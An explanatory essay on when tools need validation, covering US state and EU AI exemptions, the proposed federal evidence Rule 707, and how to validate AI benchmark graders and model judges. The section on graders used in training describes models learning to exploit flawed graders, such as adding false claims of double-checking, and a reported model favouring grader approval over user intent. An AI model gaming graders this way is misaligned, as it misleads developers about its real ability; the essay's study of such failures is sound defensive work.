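Colorado's list of exceptions looks like California's but works differently. It exempts calculators without conditions. It exempts spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning or large language models. Adding an AI feature to a spreadsheet could therefore end its exemption.

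Both entries leave gaps. The law does not define "calculator", so a bank could use the word for a web page that takes an applicant's income and debts and returns "not eligible". It is also unclear whether a spreadsheet "uses" machine learning if it contains only the finished formula for a credit score, which a computer learned earlier in another program. The Commission's approach avoids this problem because it classifies a system by how people built it.

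### The two tools under all four texts

The answers depend on whether the tool rejects applicants automatically or gives its result to a loan officer, who reads the whole application and makes the decision:

| | Credit score, automatic | Credit score, officer decides | Spreadsheet, automatic | Spreadsheet, officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
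| US bank guidance | Probably covered | Probably covered | Exempt if no theory is behind the rules | Exempt if no theory is behind the rules |
| California | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered if the score carries real weight | Covered | Exempt |

The California row shows how the definition would treat the tools. A real bank might be exempt for another reason, because the state's privacy law does not apply to personal data covered by a federal financial privacy law. A landlord who used similar tools to choose tenants would not have that exemption.

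The EU and the bank regulators decide whether a tool is exempt by how it was built, so a loan officer's involvement makes no difference. California considers only what the tool does, so it treats the credit score and the spreadsheet the same. Colorado considers both, so an officer's involvement can exempt the spreadsheet but not the score.

A wrongly rejected applicant loses as much whether the rejection came from the spreadsheet or the score. The score may even be more accurate, since its numbers came from data. California's question is therefore more useful for deciding which tools need checking, because it at least separates tools that can reject people on their own from tools whose mistakes somebody might catch.

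The exemption works only if the loan officer catches the tool's wrong results. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were free to overrule them, so they would probably have met California's description of human involvement. A stricter exemption would require the bank to plant some wrong results and count how many its officers correct.

### An exemption for tools that do not estimate

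The bank guidance's reference to "quantitative estimates" is a more promising basis for an exemption, because some tools only apply criteria to known facts. If a law gives a benefit to anyone who earned less than $1,500 last month, a spreadsheet that compares payslips with $1,500 doesn't estimate anything. Somebody should check that the formula is right, but the result doesn't depend on any unknown fact about the applicant.

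Other tools use known facts to estimate unknown ones. The credit score estimates whether a person will repay. The bank's eligibility rules do too, though less obviously, because the managers chose them to avoid defaults. Robodebt used a yearly total to estimate what people had earned each fortnight. All of these tools can work exactly as specified and still be wrong about the person, even when the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

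A rule-maker could therefore write: "A tool needs no validation if it only applies criteria set by law or contract to facts that the affected person has confirmed, and shows that person which criterion determined the result." The benefits spreadsheet would be exempt. The credit score, the bank's eligibility rules and Robodebt would not, regardless of whether they were described as complex, new or AI.

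This wording would also cover many harmless tools, such as a shop's formula for guessing how much bread to order. Regulators would need to combine it with a test of harm like those in the previous section, preferably one that counts harm to people outside the organisation. The shop could then leave its formula unchecked, because a bad guess wastes only a few loaves, but the bank would have to compare its three rules with what happened to past borrowers.

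## A US court rule that tried to exempt "simple scientific instruments"

In August 2025, the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts published a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence that exempted "simple scientific instruments". By May 2026 it had removed the phrase from its working draft, after commenters complained that it was vague.

### Machine evidence without an expert

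Federal judges assess expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

Judges also apply this test to software that experts use. An article reprinted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' papers for May 2026 describes a patent case in which a damages expert used a commercial tool to score patents. He couldn't explain how the tool calculated the scores, and a federal court in Delaware excluded his testimony. In a New York case, an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different value each time from the same prompt.

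Rule 702 does not clearly apply if nobody calls an expert. The committee's chair, Furman, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and does not know how it works (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Another rule requires evidence that a machine's process gives accurate results, but its standard of proof is much lower than Rule 702's.

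The committee's answer was Rule 707. It would hold a machine's output to the same requirements as an expert's opinion if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person and nobody offers an expert witness.

Lawyers disagree about whether machine evidence is offered without an expert often enough to need a rule. The Department of Justice told the committee that the problem had yet to appear in court. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which someone had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. But federal public defenders said they were already seeing such evidence, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem was current. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because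 a court has no reason to write about evidence that nobody challenged.

### From "basic" to "simple"

An early draft of Rule 707 exempted "basic scientific instruments" and commercial software that was "routinely relied upon". The software exemption would have let a program skip the test just because it was familiar. Many people use Copilot at work every day, so a lawyer could have argued that its damages figures were exempt, even though it gave the New York court a different answer each time.

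The committee's August 2025 version exempted only "simple scientific instruments". A draft note gave a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer as examples. Few people would object to these, but they don't show what makes an instrument simple. The scale and the digital thermometer both contain a chip that turns a sensor's signal into a number, so the committee can't have meant to deny the exemption to everything with a chip. It may have chosen the three because they have few parts, because people have used them for a long time, or because anyone can check them against a second instrument, and each reason would put the threshold in a different place.

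There was a good case for some exemption. Suppose the weight of a parcel of drugs affects the sentence in 1,000 cases. Hiring a $2,000 expert on electronic scales for each case would cost $2 million. Weighing each parcel again on a second scale would cost very little and catch most of the same errors.

The published rule may not have needed an exemption to avoid this, though. It applied only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, and someone who reads a number off a scale is arguably not giving an expert opinion.

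### What the commenters objected to

The committee had received 59 written comments on the rule when the comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Of these, 3 gave unqualified support, 27 supported the rule with revisions, 27 opposed it, and 2 fell into none of these groups. Furman lists the vagueness of the exemption and the breadth of the term "machine-generated evidence" among the main criticisms. The two problems are connected, because if the rule covers every machine, the exemption has to make clear which ones are exempt.

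Above the Law, a legal news site, illustrates this with a calculator and a spreadsheet. A calculator is a machine and a spreadsheet runs on one, and people use the numbers they produce as evidence. But neither is obviously a "scientific instrument", so the exemption might not have covered them, however simple they were.

The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also thought the rule was too broad. According to the law firm Proskauer, the association argued that judges might apply the stricter standard to evidence they now admit routinely, such as surveillance footage and geolocation data. The argument is weak for ordinary footage, because a recording of a street isn't an opinion about it. It is stronger for geolocation data, because software calculates a phone's location from the signals it exchanged.

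Other critics feared that the rule would let in too much evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) applauds the committee's goals but argues that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Several commenters similarly worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to leave the expert out. The American College of Trial Lawyers, by contrast, endorsed the text, arguing that it would stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards for human experts.

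Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, suggested that the committee distinguish between copying data and analyzing it, which is more useful than distinguishing between simple and complex tools. Investigators often use Cellebrite to extract data from phones. Owens said a party may not need an expert if Cellebrite only copies the phone's contents, but if someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in the data, that tool is doing an expert's work. The law professor Andrea Roth drew the same line between extracting data and using software to pick out the phone's key contacts. She called it untenable to admit that kind of analysis through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

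This distinction depends on what the tool does with the data, so a single product can fall on both sides of it. It is also close to Rule 707's purpose, which is to cover machine-generated opinions. A copy can still be incomplete or corrupted, but a defence expert with access to the phone can make another copy and compare the two.

### Artificial intelligence and judicial notice

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee preferred a redraft that deletes the exemption for simple instruments and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". Furman explains that the new term makes clear the rule does not cover things like faxes, emails or data extracted from phones.

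The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that can pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A thermostat seems to meet this definition, since someone sets a temperature and the thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. Under the draft note, courts should also consider a longer description in the statute, in which AI systems form models from what they perceive and use those models to work out options. That would probably exclude the thermostat, but judges would have to decide how much weight to give the description. The Department of Justice pointed out that it uses a different definition.

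The committee kept one exemption, for facts open to judicial notice. Under Rule 201, a court can accept a fact without proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it, either because people in the area generally know it or because a source of unquestionable accuracy confirms it. Daniel Capra, who prepares the committee's drafts as its reporter, gave the example of distances from Google Maps, which courts already accept this way.

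Judicial notice has an advantage over a list of instruments because the other side can argue that the fact is in dispute. The Department of Justice objected that judicial notice is too subjective to exempt accepted technologies reliably. Asked whether it would prefer no exemption, the department said it would rather have no Rule 707, since judges can already demand experts under their general power to control how parties present evidence. Roth expected courts to agree, after a transition period, on which technologies qualify. Until then, two courts could treat the same tool differently, as they could have under the "simple scientific instruments" wording.

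The redraft is also inconsistent about what a judge has to find beyond dispute. The text of the rule exempts "facts that may be judicially noticed", such as the distance between two towns, which anyone can check on another map. Under the note, the rule does not apply if the *reliability of an AI process* is open to judicial notice. The rule's wording is safer, because the note's wording could allow a judge who considered a process reliable to admit all its results, including those nobody can look up.

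### Trying the wordings on a breath tester

Police officers use breath-alcohol testers every day, usually without being experts on how they work, and the result can determine the outcome of a case. Most drink-driving cases are in state courts, which Rule 707 would not bind, but Furman notes that the federal rules serve as a model for the states.

New Jersey's Supreme Court examined one such device, the Alcotest 7110, in *State v. Chun* (2008). The device measures alcohol both with infrared light and with a fuel cell. Experts for both sides studied its source code and found that it could report a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court accepted the device as generally reliable but ordered changes to the software and required prosecutors to produce records for each device, including its latest calibration. It also ordered a lower minimum breath volume for women over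 60, because some could not blow hard enough to give a valid sample.

Records like these help only if they are accurate and the defence can see them. To calibrate the Alcotest, a technician uses an alcohol solution that must be at the right temperature, because a warmer solution gives off more alcohol vapour. In 2016, prosecutors accused a police sergeant of skipping a required temperature check with a thermometer traceable to national standards, and of falsely certifying in the records that he had done it. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court ruled that results from devices calibrated without this check were inadmissible, which affected more than 20,000 tests. Massachusetts had a larger failure. In 2023, its highest court excluded nearly eight years of results from another Alcotest model, after the state's laboratory had withheld records of failed calibrations.

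The committee gave a digital thermometer as one example of a simple instrument. In New Jersey, nobody doubted that such a thermometer would have worked, but the accuracy of thousands of breath tests depended on someone using it.

The early wording would probably have exempted the Alcotest because police rely on it routinely, at least if a court treated its software as commercial. Under the wording "simple scientific instruments", a prosecutor could compare it with an electronic scale, since both turn a sensor's signal into a number. A defence lawyer could reply that a scale doesn't need two measuring methods and a review of its source code. Both arguments are reasonable, so the outcome would depend on the judge.

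The redraft may give the clearest answer, but not a better one. A breath tester measures something and does not obviously make a prediction, recommendation or decision, so a court would probably decide that it isn't AI and Rule 707 does not apply. If a court did call it AI, the rule's text and its note could lead to different results. A judge might take judicial notice that breath testing is reliable in general, but could not do so for a particular driver's reading of 0.09.

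Courts have long faced a similar problem with radar speed detectors. New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 1955 that prosecutors did not need an expert to explain radar in every case. It still wanted evidence that the police had set up and tested the particular device, since accepting the method without proof does not show that the device had been maintained.

The different wordings would have these effects on five kinds of output, assuming that each would count as expert testimony if it came from a person:

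| Output offered without an expert | "Basic" or "routinely relied upon" | "Simple scientific instruments" | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from a digital thermometer | Exempt | Exempt | Outside the rule, because it isn't AI |
| Reading from a breath tester | Probably exempt | Unclear | Probably outside the rule |
| Distance from Google Maps | Probably exempt | Probably covered, unless a court takes notice | Exempt if a court takes notice |
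| Damages figure from a chatbot | Arguably exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Losses calculated by ordinary accounting software | Probably exempt | Covered | Probably outside the rule |

The last row shows a drawback of changing "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence". Horizon, the software behind the wrongful convictions of British subpostmasters, produced false shortfalls without any AI. The published rule could have covered a system like that, but the redraft probably would not.

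*Chun* suggests a better way to spare courts an expert in every case. Experts from both sides examined the device model once, in depth, and prosecutors then had to show in each case that the police had maintained the particular device. An exemption could require both steps. The expert examination would cost little per test when spread over tens of thousands of tests, and maintenance records exposed the failures in both states.

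### When nobody can explain the system

The committee also had to decide whether a party could ever prove that an AI system is reliable without an expert. Capra prepared three versions. One would always require an expert to establish reliability, and another would also require the expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a court accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". Roth assumed that "provide" would allow a written statement from the expert.

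The draft note gives convincing validation tests and objective studies as examples of other proof. It lists factors for judges to consider, including whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether someone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. Another factor is whether the other side can access the system, for instance through a research licence.

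If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises courts to exclude the evidence "in most cases". But a party can overcome this by showing "through an expert" how the system was trained and by establishing, for example with validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. The committee mostly sides with the scholars who would accept good testing instead of an explanation.

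The words "through an expert" are new. The December version, in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), called for the same evidence about training and errors but did not specify who had to present it. Under the May version, good studies alone might be enough for a system people understand, but apparently not for one nobody can explain. This difference is sensible because the other side can't question the system, so it needs to question someone who knows what the training data and the tests left out.

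The note doesn't say how low the error rate has to be, or what to count as an error. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons. That rate may sound low if the police compare one suspect with one photograph. But if they search a database of a million photographs, the system will produce about 1,000 false matches. A judge therefore needs the error rate for the way the police used the system in that case.

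Jurors cannot watch a system being cross-examined, however well tested it is. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. An earlier draft said "reliable — or unreliable", but the committee removed "or unreliable".

### The October 2026 meeting

Instead of publishing the redraft for comment in May, the committee agreed unanimously to discuss it with AI specialists and practising lawyers in the autumn. The discussion is meant to decide whether Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers.

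The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, where a policy counsel from OpenAI said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. Her comment concerns whether evidence is genuine, whereas Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine.

Neither rule seems close to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cites concerns about the burden on litigators, rulemaking being slower than the technology, and how to define AI. Bellin writes that the proposal to apply the expert rules to machine-generated evidence did not survive public comment.

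If the committee revives Rule 707, it will have to publish the new version for another round of comments. Furman told members in May that even a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a version published in summer 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. Until then, an expert who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702, while a party who offers the same output without an expert may face a lower standard, depending on the judge.

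## Deciding which AI graders need validation

People who test AI systems also tend to trust simple instruments more than complex ones. Their instruments are graders, which score a system's output. An exact-match script passes an answer if it is identical to a stored one. Unit tests are short programs that run submitted code and check what it does. Answers that a program can't easily check, such as research proposals, often go to a model judge, a language model with instructions for marking.

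People often compare a model judge's marks with those of human experts before relying on it, but use scripts and unit tests without checking them this way. There are good reasons for this. A script is deterministic, usually short enough to read, and unaffected by a confident tone, while a model judge is opaque and may mark the same answer differently on a second try. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and decided against a model judge because it would add "an extraneous source of error". They rewrote the problems to have numerical answers, which are easy to compare with a key.

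### Mistakes in the answer key

Simple grading did not prevent mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system in the test, at first seemed to get several problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, and in all but one case the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each error in the key had lowered Astra's score by two percentage points. Once they corrected the key, Astra scored 49 out of 50.

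An engineer could test an exact-match script completely, but that would show only that it compares answers correctly with the key. The key is the script's specification, so if the key contains errors, the script can meet its specification and still grade answers incorrectly.

Errors in an answer key also matter more as models improve, so a key that was accurate enough for last year's models may not be accurate enough for this year's. Suppose a key is wrong on 3 questions in 100. A model that truly gets 60 right will lose about 42 marks, about 2 of them because of the key. A model that truly gets 98 right will lose about 5 marks, about 3 of them because of the key.

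Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to find out why six widely used benchmarks had marked leading models wrong. The physicists attributed only 19 of 308 errors to the models. On four of the benchmarks, they reviewed every question on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts:

| Benchmark | Type of grader | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or key | Grader rejected a right answer | Model was wrong |
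|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Fixed rules | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Fixed rules | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Includes a model judge | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | Model judge | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around some balls of weight *P*. The answer key gives √6*P*/18. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but scored zero because the grading script counts the edits needed to turn an answer into the stored formula.

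The graders with fixed rules, the kind people habitually trust, rejected right answers on 88 of 130 questions, compared with 7 of 120 for the graders that used a model judge. Each question got only one label, so a faulty key may hide a grader's mistake, and HLE-Physics had many faulty keys. With the faulty questions left out, the fixed rules were still to blame more often, in 88 of 91 cases compared with 7 of 16 for the graders with a model judge.

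These figures don't measure how many wrong answers passed, because the physicists reviewed only rejected answers on these four benchmarks. A lenient model judge would do well in such an audit. Even so, Ansari and colleagues trusted a model judge with all their corrected scores.

The largest category is faulty questions and answer keys, which affect both kinds of grader equally. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, experts repaired 29 questions or keys and dropped one. With the same model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% before the changes to 87% after. Checking whether that judge agreed with experts about which answers matched the key would not have revealed these faults.

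### Unit tests that reject working code

Unit tests avoid the problem of equivalent formulas because they check what code does, however the programmer wrote it. But they can require things that the task never mentioned. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem only if its code passes every test. Before the benchmark's release in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

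The review missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's earlier models had often failed. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flawed ones among the 362 problems outside the audit. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description did not mention that name, so a working solution that used another name failed.

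Tests like this can also reward a model for having seen the solution before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, the model recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The tests required that setting even though the description did not.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which software engineers and AI agents then reviewed separately. The engineers judged 249 of them to be broken. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200.

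*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes a user's audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counts tasks whose tests check too little, so incomplete code can pass. This was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, which leaves about 25% with other faults.

The best models now pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering the solution or submitting incomplete code that still passed the tests. So neither a pass nor a fail on these tasks is reliable evidence.

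The number of ways to write a correct answer is a better guide to whether a grading script needs validation than the script's length. A multiple-choice question has one correct letter, so a script that reads the letter correctly could reasonably be exempt once someone has checked the questions and the answer key. Numbers can differ in rounding and units, formulas can take many equivalent forms, and two working programs may share almost no code. For these, evaluators need to check whether the grader recognises correct answers that are written differently from the stored one.

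### How well model judges agree with experts

A model judge that marks physics answers can compare them with the correct answers. Judging work without an answer key is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones.

A model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. Guessing would agree 50% of the time. The AI graders agreed between 41% and 60% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed most often.

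More capable models were not reliably better judges. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues describe both as at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points either way, so the results are too imprecise to rank the judges. But they are a good reason to validate a new judge instead of assuming that a more capable model will grade better.

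Some of the models' mistakes depended on the order of the proposals. Swapping two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. An evaluator can test for this without experts by showing the judge every pair in both orders. Averaging the two results removes the advantage of coming first, but judges whose preferences shifted more tended to be less accurate even after averaging.

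The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question made the models 17 points more accurate, though this was measured on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18, which is worse than chance.

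The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard too. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used little computation and could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results, so a judge could in principle disagree with the researchers and be right.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a very different result on tasks with measurable outcomes. Models and human experts designed series of experiments on eight problems in AI development, and a separate AI agent carried out the models' experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human experts to reach the same score. But designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, and the model saw the result of each experiment before choosing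 the next. A good score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the other, and a model judge needs validation on the kind of grading it will do.

### Measuring a grader's mistakes

To validate a grader, an evaluator needs a sample of answers that experts have marked. The sample should include both answers the grader passed and answers it rejected, because wrongly passing an answer and wrongly rejecting one have different effects. The experts should mark the answers before they see the grader's marks. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had engineers form their own view of each task before reading the automatic analysis.

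The sample gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A script that accepts only one way of writing a formula has low sensitivity, and unit tests that accept incomplete code have low specificity.

Experts make mistakes too, as the physics problems showed, so an evaluator should look again at answers on which the grader and the experts disagree. Discussion can help. In a study by Baig and colleagues, researchers' first preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. But leaving out uncertain cases makes the sample easier than the work the grader will do, so the grader's sensitivity and specificity may be lower in use. The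 evaluator should report how many cases they left out.

The overall rate of agreement can make a useless grader look good. If 90% of the answers are right, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

*kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).*

The grader that passes everything would agree with the experts 90% of the time by chance alone, so its kappa is zero. In TASTE, chance agreement is 50%, so the researchers' 77% gives a kappa of 0.54. Fable 5's 60% gives 0.20, which is a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing.

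### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct its scores. The answers that pass are the right ones it recognises plus the wrong ones it lets through:

*observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).*

Solving this for the true rate gives

*true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).*

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 50% of a model's answers. The true share of right answers is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Out of 1,000 answers, 429 are right, and the grader passes 386 of them. It also passes 114 of the 571 wrong answers, for a total of 500.

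The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the figures used in it. If experts found the specificity of 0.8 by marking 100 wrong answers, its 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and the true rate could be from 35% to 49%. With 1,000 wrong answers, the range narrows to between 41% and 45%. The formula also becomes less useful as a grader gets worse, because it divides by a smaller number. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

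To assess a single model more directly, the evaluator can have experts mark a random sample of the answers that passed and another of those that failed. In the example, they would find about 77% of the passes and 9% of the failures to be correct. Since half the answers passed, the true rate of correct answers is half of 77% plus half of 9%, or 43%. This method doesn't assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same as in an earlier study, but experts have to mark new samples for every model.

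### When the graded model changes

Evaluators would like to validate a grader once and then use it for every new model. That works only if the new model's answers are as easy to mark as the old one's. The PHYBench results show how badly this can fail even for a fixed script. The last column below is the share of right answers that the script must have accepted if the corrected scores are accurate and no wrong answers passed. It is a rough estimate, because Ansari and colleagues removed 13 of the 100 questions before calculating the corrected scores:

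| Model | Original score | Corrected score | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% | 52% |

Gemini originally scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but their corrected scores were almost equal. The script applied the same rules to all three models, so the differences probably come largely from how each model wrote its formulas. Correcting GPT-5.6 Sol's score using the script's sensitivity on Gemini's answers would have given an estimated true score of about 51%.

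A drop in a grader's specificity can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. The grader in the earlier example passed 50% of answers when 43% were right. If a new model is right equally often but its wrong answers are more convincing, the grader's specificity might fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The grader would then pass 61% of answers, and a developer might announce an 11-point improvement.

Evaluators should therefore revalidate a grader whenever they use it on a new model, whether the grader is a script or another model. This check can be smaller than the original study. Experts could mark 50 of the new model's passes and 50 of its failures, and the evaluator would need a larger sample only if the results differed clearly from the earlier ones. Evaluators should run the same check after any change to a model judge, including its instructions, and after a large rise in scores, because a larger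 share of the remaining failures is then likely to be grading errors.

### Graders used to train models

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. If the grader passes some wrong answers, the model will produce more of those too.

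Suppose a model judge passes any answer that ends with a claim to have double-checked the result, and only 1 answer in 1,000 ends that way. If the judge is used only to report a score, this flaw raises the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the judge is used in training, answers with the claim score well even when they are wrong, so the model learns to add it more often. If every answer eventually ends with the claim, the same judge passes them all, and its specificity falls to zero.

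Flawed unit tests could have similar effects. Training on tests that check too little would reward incomplete code, and tests that require a function name the task doesn't mention would reward guessing what the tests contain. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for scores on flawed benchmarks can reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. They advise developers to expect some grader errors and choose training methods that tolerate them.

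*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression and does not establish that faulty graders in training caused the behavior.

A developer who finds a mistake in a grader used for reporting can correct the published score with a formula. A formula can't fix a mistake found after the grader has been used for training, because the model has already learned from the wrong marks, and the developer may have to train it again. A training run can also use a grader millions of times, while a report might use it a thousand times. By the cost test, both differences justify spending more on validating graders used for training.

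Graders used in training also need a different kind of check, because a random sample of ordinary answers is unlikely to include a rare trick that training could make common. Even if a grader correctly rejected 300 wrong answers in a row, the rule of three would only put its rate of false passes below 1%. A million wrong answers could still include up to 10,000 false passes, each a chance for the model to learn a trick. Developers should therefore have people or other models search deliberately for wrong answers that pass, and repair the grader before training starts.

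During training, developers can keep a second grader that has no influence on the model and have experts mark fresh samples at intervals. If the training grader's pass rate rises from 50% to 80% while the experts' pass rate rises only from 43% to 45%, the model has mostly learned to satisfy the training grader. Developers should stop the run and read the answers that grader passed and the experts rejected.

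## Who classifies a tool, and how often they agree

Developers usually decide which graders to validate. Many laws leave a similar decision to the makers or buyers of a tool, who save money if they decide it is exempt. This is practical because they know the tool best and no regulator could examine all software before anyone used it. But it works only if they interpret the exemption as lawmakers intended and someone can find out when they don't.

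Who classifies hiring software depends on which law applies. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that makes the software decides whether it is exempt from the strictest rules, while in New York City each employer that uses it decides.

### The EU's exemption for narrow tasks

The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and border control. (The Act's definition of AI settles separately whether it covers a program at all.) A system on the list can still be exempt. Under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, it must pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification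 of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes examples for each:

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
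| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant laws | Recommending what to decide in the case |

By the same reasoning, a program that converts job applicants' CVs to a standard format could be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants could not.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, finances or health. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses a program to detect hiring decisions that depart from the company's usual pattern. The program could meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

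The European Commission also says a company can't avoid the Act by splitting one system into several narrow ones if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Requiring a human to approve each result doesn't create an exemption either, although it can under California's rules. In the draft's general principles, the Commission explains that forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising promotes them.

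All four conditions concern a system's task and its role in a decision, not the harm a mistake could cause. Once a system meets a condition, the draft requires no separate assessment of its risk, though it states that "certain risks might remain". For example, software that converts scanned visa documents to text might misread a date on a bank statement and contribute to a refusal.

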